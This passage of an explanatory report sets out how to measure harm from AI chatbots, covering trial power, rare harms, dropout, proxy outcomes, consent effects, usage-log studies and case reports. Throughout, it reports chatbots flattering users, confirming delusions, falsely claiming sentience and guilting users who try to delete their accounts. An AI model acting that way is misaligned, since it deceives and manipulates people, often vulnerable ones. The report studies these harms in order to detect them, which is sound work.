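The results would be harder to interpret than those for social media. Someone who uses AI less after the payments end may have lost a habit or found a colleague or website that answers their questions better. Limits on total minutes would also work poorly for AI, because a person may be content to spend three hours writing code with a chatbot but regret 20 minutes asking it whether to leave their husband. The app would need to let people restrict particular uses, such as advice about relationships or conversations after midnight. Researchers could then compare how much people cut back on each use without being paid.

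## What size, length and kind of harm a trial can detect

Several of the trials described so far detected no effect on loneliness or wellbeing. That is evidence of safety only if the trial would probably have detected a harm that existed. A trial's power is the probability that it detects a harm of a given size if that harm exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which leaves a one in five chance of missing a harm of that size.

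### Small average effects

If each arm has n people, whose scores have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference between the arms' averages is σ√(2/n). In a two-sided 5% test, the difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

If the AI's true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall short of that line half the time, so the power would be only 50%. To reach 80%, the true effect has to be another 0.842 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.842 standard deviations below its centre. If Δ is the true effect, then

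Δ = (1.96 + 0.842) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the standard formula, which Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) explain to heart surgeons in *Statistical primer*:

n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.842)² / Δ²

Since Δ/σ is the standardised effect d, this simplifies to n = 15.7 / d². A trial needs 393 people in each arm to detect a d of 0.2, and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the same figure. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a d of 0.1 requires about 1,570 in each arm.

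Rearranged, the formula gives the smallest effect that n people per arm can detect with 80% power, which is 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. With about 400 people at each dose, Kirk and colleagues could detect a difference of 0.20 between two doses. Combining doses into groups of 800 lowered that to 0.14, and adjusting for people's starting scores could lower both figures further.

Many chatbot experiments are much smaller, so they can miss small harms and often overestimate the harms they find. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), a study of companion chatbots, planned for 162 people in six groups, enough to detect a medium effect, equivalent to a d of about 0.5 between two groups. Even with only two groups of 81, the study would detect a true d of 0.2 only about a quarter of the time. The difference between those groups would have to reach a d of 0.31 to be significant, so whenever the study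 detected the effect, it would overestimate it by at least half.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 proposed standards, recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims. This changes the 1.96 in the formula to 2.807 and raises the number of people needed by 70%, to about 670 per arm for a d of 0.2.

Finding out who is most at risk takes even more people. If half the participants are lonely, the AI's effect on lonely people and its effect on the rest are each estimated from half the sample, and the difference between the two estimates includes the error in both. Detecting a gap of 0.2 between the two effects therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.2, or about 1,570 per arm. This is one reason why the sycophancy trial, which did not find that some users were more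 susceptible than others, is weak evidence that no such users exist.

### Rare harms

Some harms are better counted than averaged, such as losing a job or being admitted to hospital. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of people harmed in the two arms, and p̄ the average of the two. Hickey and colleagues give the formula as

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The square roots take the place of σ. They measure how much a yes-or-no outcome varies, the first if both arms have the same risk and the second if their risks are p₁ and p₂. For a harm that rises from 2 to 4 per 1,000, both roots are about 0.0773, so n = 0.2167² / 0.002², or about 11,700.

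| Harm | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| d = 0.2 | 393 |
| d = 0.1 | 1,570 |
| d = 0.05 | 6,280 |
| Rise from 20% to 40% | 82 |
| Rise from 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| Rise from 0.2% to 0.4% | 11,700 |

The last three rows all show a doubling of risk. The rarest harm needs the most people because a trial's ability to detect a change in risk depends on the number of cases, and even with 11,700 people per arm there would be only about 23 cases in one arm and 47 in the other. A harm this rare can still matter a great deal, because the number needed to harm is 500, so a product with 10 million users would harm 20,000 of them.

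Counting the people harmed can also require fewer participants than comparing averages when a harm is severe but affects few people. In the earlier example, one person in twenty becomes two standard deviations lonelier, so the average effect is a d of 0.1, which takes 1,570 people per arm to detect. Suppose researchers instead count everyone whose loneliness gets sharply worse, and this happens to everyone the AI harms and to 1% of people even without the AI. The share then rises from 1% to about 6%, which takes only about 210 people per arm to detect. Researchers who report only averages may therefore miss a harm they could have found in the same data. Counting does require them to choose the cut-off for "sharply worse" before seeing the results.

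### When nobody reports harm

If a trial of n people records no cases of a harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. When each person's risk is p, the chance that nobody is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small and falls to 5% when np is about 3. A risk higher than 3/n would therefore have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some were reporting that no patient had died in their series of operations. The rule works well for groups of more than about 30.

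Kirk and colleagues gave about 800 people a relationship-seeking AI, and participants used the "Report Harm" button only for technical faults. The 95% upper limit on the rate of reported harm is therefore about 3/800, or 1 in 270. A harm that occurs in 1 user in 1,000 would have a 45% chance of affecting nobody in a group this size.

That limit applies to reports of harm, which may be much rarer than harm. The button appeared during conversations, so it was of little use to someone who lay awake afterwards. A person who is growing dependent on a chatbot may enjoy it and see nothing to report. If only one harmed person in ten would have pressed the button, the upper limit on harm itself would be about 1 in 27. Systematically asking every participant about harms, such as lost sleep or missed work, would support a tighter limit on harm.

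If a trial does record a case, the researchers still have to work out whether the AI caused it. Among 800 adults followed for a month, some will have a crisis whichever chatbot they use, so one case in the warm arms and none in the cold arms would be almost no evidence about the cause.

### Why long-term harm is harder to detect

A trial cannot detect harm that begins after it ends, however many people take part. For harms that build up gradually, making a trial longer can help far more than making it larger. Suppose a chatbot increases loneliness by 0.01 standard deviations a month. Detecting the effect after one month would take 157,000 people per arm. After a year, the effect would be 0.12 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 1,090 people per arm.

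Keeping those people in the trial is difficult. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion app, and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 (37%) responded. With the same losses, a trial that needs 1,090 people per arm at the end would have to start with about 2,940 per arm. This is still far fewer than 157,000, so dropout alone is not a reason to prefer short trials.

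Recruiting more people makes up for the number who drop out but doesn't remove the bias that dropout can cause. Hickey and colleagues point out that the simple correction, dividing the required sample size by the share of people expected to stay, assumes that people go missing completely at random. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 people in each arm, an AI raises the share of people harmed from 5% to 10%. After a year, 40% of unharmed people answer the survey, but only 20% of harmed people do.

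| | Harmed | Harmed and answered | Unharmed and answered | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 100 | 20 | 360 | 5.3% |
| Control arm | 50 | 10 | 380 | 2.6% |

The difference shrinks from 5 points to 2.7, so the number needed to harm appears to be 37 instead of 20. This happens even though the response rates are nearly equal, at 38% and 39%. Similar dropout in both arms, which several of the AI trials report, therefore doesn't rule out this bias. The Character.AI researchers applied a statistical correction that models who comes back, but any such correction depends on assumptions about people whose outcomes nobody observed.

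People also change how much AI they use. Of the 439 who answered, 108 no longer used chatbots. In a trial of that length, many people in the exposed arm would have stopped using them. Many controls would also have started, a problem called contamination, which makes the arms more alike.

Hickey and colleagues describe a heart surgery trial that compared two ways of bypassing a blocked artery. In one arm, 16.4% of patients didn't get their assigned operation, and in the other, 3.9% didn't. If they all got the other operation instead and were otherwise typical, the difference in outcomes between the arms would shrink to 80% of its true size, and the surgeons would need 57% more patients to detect it. In an AI trial, if half the control group used a similar chatbot at home, the difference would halve and the researchers would need four times as many people.

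Comparing two versions of an AI doesn't avoid this. Before Kirk and colleagues' trial began, a third of participants said they had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% of all participants did so weekly and another 4% daily. Someone assigned to the coldest version could therefore still use a warm AI outside the trial. Researchers can ask about this use or record it, but they shouldn't drop the people who do it, because those people may differ between the arms.

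The AI changes too. If researchers choose a model, spend six months recruiting, follow people for two years and take six months to publish, their results describe a model that is three years old. The 2026 guidelines recommend fixing the version for the whole study and treating each result as evidence about one configuration of model, task and users. Fixing the version keeps the exposure constant, but it becomes less like what people are using as the study goes on. Letting the company update the model would keep the trial current and test the effect of access to that company's product, but researchers could not tell which behaviour caused the effect.

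Results about a behaviour, such as warmth, may stay useful for longer than results about a particular model. If researchers know how different levels of warmth affect people, they can measure a new model's warmth and predict its effect from the old dose-response curve. This assumes that the same level of warmth has the same effect in a more capable system, which a short trial could partly check.

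### Proxies that fail

Proxy outcomes are meant to help trials detect harms that are rare or slow to appear, and they often make an effect easier to detect. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials and found an average power of 76% when the outcome was advanced cancer and 37% when it was death from cancer. But a proxy is useful only if changing it also changes the outcome that matters, and in a heart-drug trial from the late 1980s the proxy failed badly in this respect.

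People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have more of them are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs that suppress the extra beats therefore seemed likely to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients whose extra beats a drug had already been shown to suppress. Researchers randomly assigned 755 of them to a drug (encainide or flecainide) and 743 to a placebo.

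After an average of ten months, 63 people taking the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 taking the placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's (1991) summary of the final results. The drugs therefore killed about one extra patient for every 21 treated. Anyone who had looked only at heartbeats would have concluded that the drugs worked. Counting milder harms would not have revealed the danger either, because non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups. AI researchers also rely on mild signs of harm, so they could miss serious harm in the same way.

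*Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists other examples besides CAST, including fluoride treatment for osteoporosis, which made bones denser but increased the number of fractures.

A proxy can predict what happens to individuals and still fail to predict the effect of a treatment. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a paper on cancer trials, gives several reasons, including that the treatment may affect the final outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy, or that another factor may affect both the proxy and the outcome. A chatbot that keeps someone company at night could lower their loneliness score but worsen their health because they sleep less. Lonely people may die younger partly because illness both keeps them at home and shortens their lives, so a chatbot that made healthy people slightly lonelier might not shorten theirs.

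*Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* explains that international guidelines for drug trials call for three kinds of evidence before a proxy can be used in place of a real outcome. The link should be biologically plausible, the proxy should predict the outcome in population studies, and trials should show that treatments that change the proxy produce a corresponding change in the outcome. Loneliness has the first two kinds of evidence. Sadness at the end of a week's conversations has a plausible link to dependence, but nobody has yet shown that people who report it later have problems controlling their use.

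None of the proxies in the AI trials described here has the third kind of evidence. To get it, researchers would have to run several trials that each measured both a proxy, such as sadness at parting, and a later outcome, such as lost sleep or lost friendships a year on. They could then check whether the trials with the largest effects on the proxy also had the largest effects on the outcome. One trial wouldn't be enough. The cancer simulations show that a trial can easily find an effect on a good proxy and none on the real outcome, simply because it has less power to detect the second.

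### Whether consent spoils the measurement

Participants learn during the consent process that researchers are looking for harm, which may change their answers. Someone who has read that chatbots can cause dependence may watch for signs of it, or play them down to seem in control. This biases the comparison between arms only if participants' guesses about the study depend on which arm they are in.

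Drug researchers limit such guesses by giving the control group an identical-looking pill. Warmth and flattery can't be disguised like this, because participants experience them. Researchers can avoid mentioning that other versions exist, and a trial with five strengths of a trait gives participants fewer clues than one that compares a chatbot with nothing. Even so, participants' impressions of one feature affect their impressions of another. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some participants used an AI with no memory, and those given a warm version rated it 13 points higher out of 100 for seeming to remember their earlier conversations.

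Some researchers ask participants at the end of a trial which version they think they had. The answers are hard to use because a person who has grown attached to a chatbot may guess from that attachment that it was the warm version. Excluding people who guessed correctly would then remove the people the AI had affected most.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, posted June 2026) gives more direct evidence of what happens when people know about the behaviour under test. The trial recruited 2,800 people, about 700 per arm, the number the formula gives for a d of 0.15. Each person discussed a real dispute from their life over eight turns with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. The arms differed only in the banner above the chat. The first arm had no banner,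 and the second had one stating that the chatbot was AI. The third arm's banner added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the fourth's also warned that this harms relationships and wellbeing.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure among the 2,610 people in the analysis. The other two labels changed how people saw the chatbot but had no clear effect on how it influenced them.

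| Outcome, compared with no label | Sycophancy warning (d) | Warning that also described the harm (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

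If this result holds more widely, researchers can tell participants that an AI may flatter them and still observe most of its influence. But the trial doesn't rule out a modest reduction in that influence. The team had decided in advance to conclude that a warning made no meaningful difference only if the interval excluded an improvement of 0.15. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals for both warnings extend to about 0.2, so the trial doesn't support that conclusion.

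It is also unclear how much influence there was to reduce, because every participant talked to a sycophantic AI and the trial therefore couldn't measure the effect of sycophancy. The team relied on earlier experiments for that. A drop of 0.09 would be less than a fifth of an effect of 0.5 but nearly half of an effect of 0.2.

One eight-turn conversation supports only a narrow claim about consent. A banner that people can ignore is different from a form they have to read and sign. Over several weeks, participants might learn to discount flattery they had been warned about, or forget the warning. Disclosure may also change the effects of persuasion or claims of friendship differently from those of flattery. A better test would randomly assign people to a vague or a detailed consent form at the start of a month-long trial and check whether the AI's effect differed between the two groups.

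In the table, disclosure reduced people's stated likelihood of using the chatbot again by 0.11 to 0.15, almost as much as the effects of about 0.2 seen over three weeks in the sycophancy trial. In a trial of dependence, a consent form that describes the AI's behaviour could therefore hide some of that behaviour's effect on how much people say they want to return, even if the effect on their judgement remained.

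Consent also affects who takes part, and volunteers may be less vulnerable than other users. Suppose 2% of users are highly susceptible and a warm chatbot seriously harms one in ten of them. A trial of 800 typical users would produce 1.6 cases on average, with a 20% chance of none. If susceptible people volunteer half as often, the average falls to 0.8 and the chance of none rises to 45%. Ethics committees may also require researchers to exclude the people at greatest risk, which would lower the average further.

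Participants who stay in a trial tend to be those who like the experience. In Kirk and colleagues' study, 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed it. Pay also affects exposure, since a bonus for finishing each week can keep someone talking to a chatbot they would otherwise have abandoned.

### Designs that help

The most direct way to increase a trial's power is to make it large and simple, asking many people a few questions and collecting the rest of the data automatically. An AI company could randomly vary its chatbot's warmth among consenting users, and 11,700 people per arm would be a small fraction of a popular product's users. The company's records would show who used the chatbot at 3 a.m. but not who stopped seeing friends, so the trial would still need surveys or, with permission, health and employment records.

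Adjusting for baseline scores reduces the number of people a trial needs to detect an average effect. If the correlation between scores before and after the trial is r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, detecting a d of 0.1 takes about 570 people per arm instead of 1,570. The adjustment helps with stable traits such as loneliness, but not with rare events that nobody has experienced at the start.

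For rare events, Hickey and colleagues suggest counting several outcomes together. If the combined rate of job loss, hospital admission and similar events rises from 10 to 20 per 1,000, a trial needs about 2,300 people per arm. But if the AI affects only one of these events and the combined rate rises from 10 to 12 per 1,000, the trial needs about 42,700 per arm, far more than the 11,700 needed to study that event alone. Combining outcomes reduces the number of people needed only if the AI increases most of them.

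Researchers can also pool small trials. Four trials with 400 people per arm give about as much information as one with 1,600 per arm if they measure the same outcomes after similar exposures, but at present trials rarely do. Loneliness, social health and satisfaction with social contact are related, but a result for one doesn't replicate a result for another.

Staggered access helps when people would refuse to join a control group that never gets the product. Researchers randomly assign everyone a starting date, such as now, in six months or in a year. Just before the last group starts, they can compare people with twelve months of use, six months and none on the same day, so news events and the season affect every group alike. The comparison with non-users ends when the last group gets access, so this design can't detect harms that take longer than the longest wait to appear. It also works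 only for a product or feature that people can't easily get elsewhere, such as a new companion mode or a school's own tutor.

Surveying participants again after a trial costs less than extending their exposure. A team that has run a month-long trial can survey the same people a year later, including those who quit early, and compare them by the arm they were first assigned to. If the effect has faded from 0.2 to 0.05 by then, the trial would need 6,280 people per arm to detect it. A later survey is therefore most useful for finding effects that have persisted or grown, and for learning whether the proxies measured during the trial predicted later outcomes.

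Enrichment means recruiting people who are more likely to be harmed. Suppose a harm doubles from 2 to 4 per 1,000 in the general population, and from 20 to 40 per 1,000 among people who already use a companion chatbot for hours every night. A trial of those users needs about 1,140 people per arm, compared with 11,700 for a trial of the general population. CAST could detect extra deaths among 1,498 people partly because its patients were already at high risk. However, the result of an enriched trial may not apply to anyone else. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended CAST's findings to many heart patients unlike those in the trial.

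Enriched trials don't have to increase anyone's exposure. Researchers could recruit heavy users of a warm chatbot and randomly assign half of them to a less warm version. If the harm is already happening, the group using the less warm version should experience less of it.

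## What surveys, usage records and case reports add

Some harms take years to develop, affect very few people or arise only when someone talks to a chatbot for hours a day. Researchers can look for these harms without exposing anyone to them, by surveying users repeatedly, analysing AI companies' records or studying people who say a chatbot has harmed them. But the people they observe chose how to use AI, so these methods are weaker than trials at identifying causes.

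### Following people for a year

Folk and Dunn's survey, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, ran for twelve months, while the trials that assigned people to chatbots lasted four weeks at most. According to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), the researchers questioned 2,149 people in Britain, the US, Canada and Australia every four months. In each round, 26% to 30% had recently used a chatbot socially, for example to get advice on a life decision or just to talk.

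To find out which came first, loneliness or chatbot use, researchers can use a lagged design, which predicts later answers from earlier ones. In its simplest form, it consists of two equations:

Lₜ₊₁ = aLₜ + bCₜ

Cₜ₊₁ = cCₜ + dLₜ

Here L is loneliness, C is chatbot use and t is the survey round. The number b is above zero if, among people who were equally lonely in March, those who used chatbots more were lonelier in July. The number d is above zero if, among people who used chatbots equally in March, the lonelier ones used them more in July. An effect can't come before its cause, so if only d is above zero, loneliness probably leads to chatbot use.

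Folk and Dunn found that emotional isolation, measured with a single question, predicted later chatbot use, and that chatbot use predicted later isolation. With their broader measure of social connection, they found only the link from loneliness to later chatbot use. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, so chatbot use is less likely to change it than to change a feeling of isolation.

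Measurement error could produce the same pattern. Suppose loneliness makes people use chatbots more, but chatbots have no effect on loneliness. A single question measures loneliness imprecisely, so if two people give the same answer in March, the one who uses chatbots more is probably lonelier. That person will probably also give a lonelier answer in July, which pushes b above zero. If people's true loneliness stays constant, has a correlation of 0.3 with chatbot use and explains 60% of the variation in answers, b is about 0.10 in standardised units. With a better measure that raises the 60% to 90%, b is only about 0.03. Asking several questions about isolation would reduce this problem.

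In a lagged design, a shared cause can also look like an effect. Someone whose closest friend moves away may turn to a chatbot within a week but feel loneliest months later. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups and relocations, but no questionnaire covers everything. Only 979 people answered all four surveys, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health.

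### Daily use and depression

Large surveys can reveal patterns across a population. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 20,847 people gave in spring 2025. About 10% used AI at least daily. Of these, 32.0% had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, daily users' odds of such symptoms were 29% higher. Starting from 25.9%, that means about five more people in every hundred with these symptoms.

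The details don't clearly show that AI use causes depression. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher on a 27-point scale of depressive symptoms, but those who used it several times a day scored only 0.86 points higher. Personal use was associated with depression, while use for work or school wasn't. Perlis and colleagues write that their results fit equally well with depression leading people to use more AI, or with neither causing the other. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese students, how often students used AI was unrelated to depression, but those who used it for companionship had slightly more symptoms and those who used it to look up information had fewer.

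The same team then used target trial emulation, which analyses people's answers over time as if they came from a trial. Researchers choose a starting date, define the exposure and weight the data so that exposed and unexposed people are similar in the traits the survey measured. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) compared people who used AI at least several times a week with everyone else. The change in depression scores was 0.18 points lower among the frequent users, with an interval from −0.94 to 0.59, which makes an average increase of a full point unlikely.

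This study could also have missed harm. The frequent users were already using AI at the start, so any harm it had done by then wouldn't appear as a change. Anyone who had cut back because AI made them feel worse would count as an infrequent user. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 people returned for the follow-up. The team acknowledges that its method can't rule out "substantial effects in a very small subset of individuals" (quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression*).

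### What companies' records show

AI companies hold records of what users and chatbots wrote to each other, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues used a language model to check conversations for signs such as loneliness or affection towards the chatbot. They focused on about 6,000 people who had each been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day.

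Phang and colleagues could link conversations to users, so they calculated how often each sign appeared in each person's conversations. Most of these heavy users showed most of the signs rarely or never. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the rates mostly stayed level or fell, but they rose for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in these people's lives had caused the rise.

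*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, looked for a more serious problem. It used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. One rating measured the potential to distort a user's view of reality, and was "severe" if the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. The team considers this figure a minimum, because people who come to regret following an AI's advice may never return to tell it.

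Errors in the AI's ratings could also make the problem look more common than it is. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but even a small error rate matters when the problem is so rare. If the AI wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported figure.

The rates are also per conversation. If 50,000 people each have 20 conversations a month and 0.076% of those conversations are severe, there are 760 severe conversations a month, but the number of people affected depends on how those 760 are distributed among users.

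| How the severe conversations are distributed | People affected in a month | People affected in a year |
|---|---|---|
| At random among all users | 1.5% | 17% |
| All among the same few people, whose every conversation is severe | 0.076% | 0.076% |

Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones. They analysed each conversation separately to protect privacy, so their data can't show how many users would have those conversations. Phang and colleagues found that emotional conversations are concentrated among a few users, which suggests that severe ones may be too.

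Surveys can supply rates per person. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of 1,805 US adults under 50, 5.5% said they regularly spent hours discussing their mental health with AI. This measures how common the exposure is but doesn't show how many of those people it harms.

The Claude study also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions. A company that relied on these ratings could mistake a harmful conversation for a good one.

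### What cases reveal

People who describe their own experiences can report harms that researchers didn't think to measure. Karen Shen and colleagues at the University of British Columbia analysed 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to AI chatbots or worried that they might be. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes some who had deleted an app and then downloaded it again, and others who said it was affecting their work or relationships. Failed attempts to quit are better evidence of dependence than the sadness at parting that Kirk and colleagues measured. The posts also suggest features worth testing, such as a Character.AI message telling people who try to delete their account that they will lose "the love we shared".

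Chat logs give a more detailed account of how a crisis develops. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a team led by Jared Moore of Stanford analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbot falsely presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that more than 70% of the AI's output was sycophantic. Moore's team also found 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts, but this count doesn't show how many of the 19 people had such thoughts.

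Logs can show whether a strange belief first came up in a user's message or in the chatbot's reply, but not what the person believed before the log began or whether they had stopped sleeping or taking medication. The team selected the 19 people because they reported harm, and found many of them through a support group and others through news stories. Without logs from equally heavy users who stayed well, it is unclear whether claims of sentience are more common in conversations that end badly.

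Doctors can learn more about a patient's history. Two of the psychiatrists who wrote *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) say they have seen chatbots play a similar part in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. The paper proposes that a chatbot affirms a mistaken belief, the user becomes more certain of it and says so, and the chatbot adapts to what the user has said. The paper also cautions that causes are hard to infer from anecdotal reports.

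Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, reports that a recent review in *JMIR Mental Health* lists worsening psychiatric symptoms, harmful advice and self-harm among the possible outcomes of emotional relationships with chatbots. Such reviews help show the range of possible harms, but counting their cases can be misleading. For example, the numbered cases in another review, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, include a survey of 1,004 students and a theoretical article.

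The rate of a harm is the number of people harmed divided by the number exposed. Case reports miss some of the people harmed and don't show how many were exposed. Most people who are harmed probably never post about it or speak to a journalist, so case reports may greatly understate the problem.

They may also overstate it, because some people would have become ill anyway. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in 2025. If 1 in 10,000 of them developed psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would be 80,000 people, many of whom would have discussed their delusions with the chatbot. A case is more convincing if the symptoms began after heavy use, eased when the person stopped and returned when they started again. Specialists who monitor approved drugs for harm look for the same pattern.

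Adding a comparison group helps, but people still choose whether to use an AI system, so users may already differ from non-users. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' Reddit posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar people. But in the researchers' interviews, users often said they had turned to an AI companion during a period of grief, loneliness or heartbreak, any of which could produce the same signs.

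### Testing AI on simulated people in crisis

Researchers can simulate users in crises that no ethics committee would let them induce in a real person. For *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues used GPT-5 to create 2,160 variations on 18 reported cases of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. The simulated people differed in age, gender and income, and their messages showed increasingly severe symptoms. The team then tested four AI models and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. Of the replies it classified, it rated 37% as making matters worse and 53% as helping.

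These figures describe only the models' replies, but whether a chatbot harms someone in a crisis also depends on whether they turn to it and how its replies affect them. The simulated users followed a script in which their situation got worse whatever the AI wrote, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have helped. The 37% isn't an estimate for ordinary conversations, because the researchers built every scenario around a known harm. The judge didn't have access to the earlier conversation. It also came from the same company as one of the models under test, so the two may have missed the same problems.

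In another simulation, Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o-mini play a user and a chatbot, and found that paranoia in each increased paranoia in the other. They acknowledge that simulated users provide limited evidence about human thinking. But simulations are quick and repeatable, so a company can test every new version of its model on the same simulated crises and fix dangerous replies before users see them.

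### How small average effects and severe cases can both be real

The trials found small or undetectable average effects on loneliness and wellbeing over a few weeks, while reports from patients, users and journalists describe delusions and suicidal thoughts. The trial results and the reports can both be accurate if severe harm is concentrated in a few people.

Suppose a chatbot makes one user in 1,000 worse by three standard deviations and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.003 standard deviations, which a trial would need about 1.7 million people per arm to detect. If the other 999 each improved by 0.01 standard deviations, the average would be an improvement of 0.007. A trial could then correctly show that the chatbot helped people on average, although it had seriously harmed one in 1,000. Counting severe cases might not reveal this harm either because, by the rule of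 three, a trial of several hundred people could easily include none.

The feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe would produce this kind of concentration. A sycophantic reply can strengthen a paranoid belief only if the user expresses one, and most people who ask about a budget or a quarrel don't. The Claude study fits this account. In conversations with a serious potential to distort the user's view of reality, users most often sought out the distortions and built on them, and the problem usually grew as the conversation went on.

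Trial participants also had much less contact with AI than the people in the case reports, so the trials would miss any harm that takes months of intense use to develop. The 19 people whose logs Moore's team studied had exchanged an average of about 20,600 messages with chatbots, dozens of times as many as the average participant in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited for that trial completed it. Some who left may have found the chatbot upsetting, while others may just have grown tired of the questionnaires.

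Small average effects and severe cases would also appear together if chatbots caused none of the crises. Researchers could test this possibility with a case-control study, which starts with people who have already had the outcome. They could recruit patients with a first episode of psychosis and similar people without one, then ask both groups for permission to examine their chat records. If 10% of the healthy group used chatbots for hours a day, and such use was associated with double the odds of psychosis, about 280 people in each group would be enough to detect the link. A trial needs 11,700 people per arm to detect a doubling from 2 to 4 cases per 1,000.

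Because a case-control study doesn't assign chatbot use at random, the researchers would have to consider other causes of psychosis, such as drug use or lack of sleep. People in the early stages of psychosis may also withdraw from friends and talk to chatbots more, months before a diagnosis. So the researchers would need to find out when each patient's symptoms began and compare only chatbot use before that date.

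## How much risk consenting participants may be exposed to

Researchers assign people to a flattering or manipulative AI because they suspect it may harm some of them. Consent makes this easier to justify, but it isn't enough for ethics committees, which also weigh the risk against the value of the results. The safeguards these committees expect change what a trial can find.

### The rules

The founding American text is *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission wrote in 1979 and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes. The commission named three principles. Respect for persons means letting capable adults decide for themselves and protecting people who are less able to. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing the benefits of research and minimizing its risks. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly, instead of experimenting on whoever is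 easiest to recruit. The commission saw a difficulty with beneficence, because avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and learning it may put participants at risk.

The Common Rule, a regulation that many US federal agencies share, puts these principles into practice. Its main threshold is minimal risk, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines by comparison with the risks of daily life and routine physical or psychological examinations. A committee may approve a riskier study if the risk is reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge. Research below the threshold faces less strict requirements. Committees can waive or modify consent for some of it, according to CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"*, a guide for clinical researchers.

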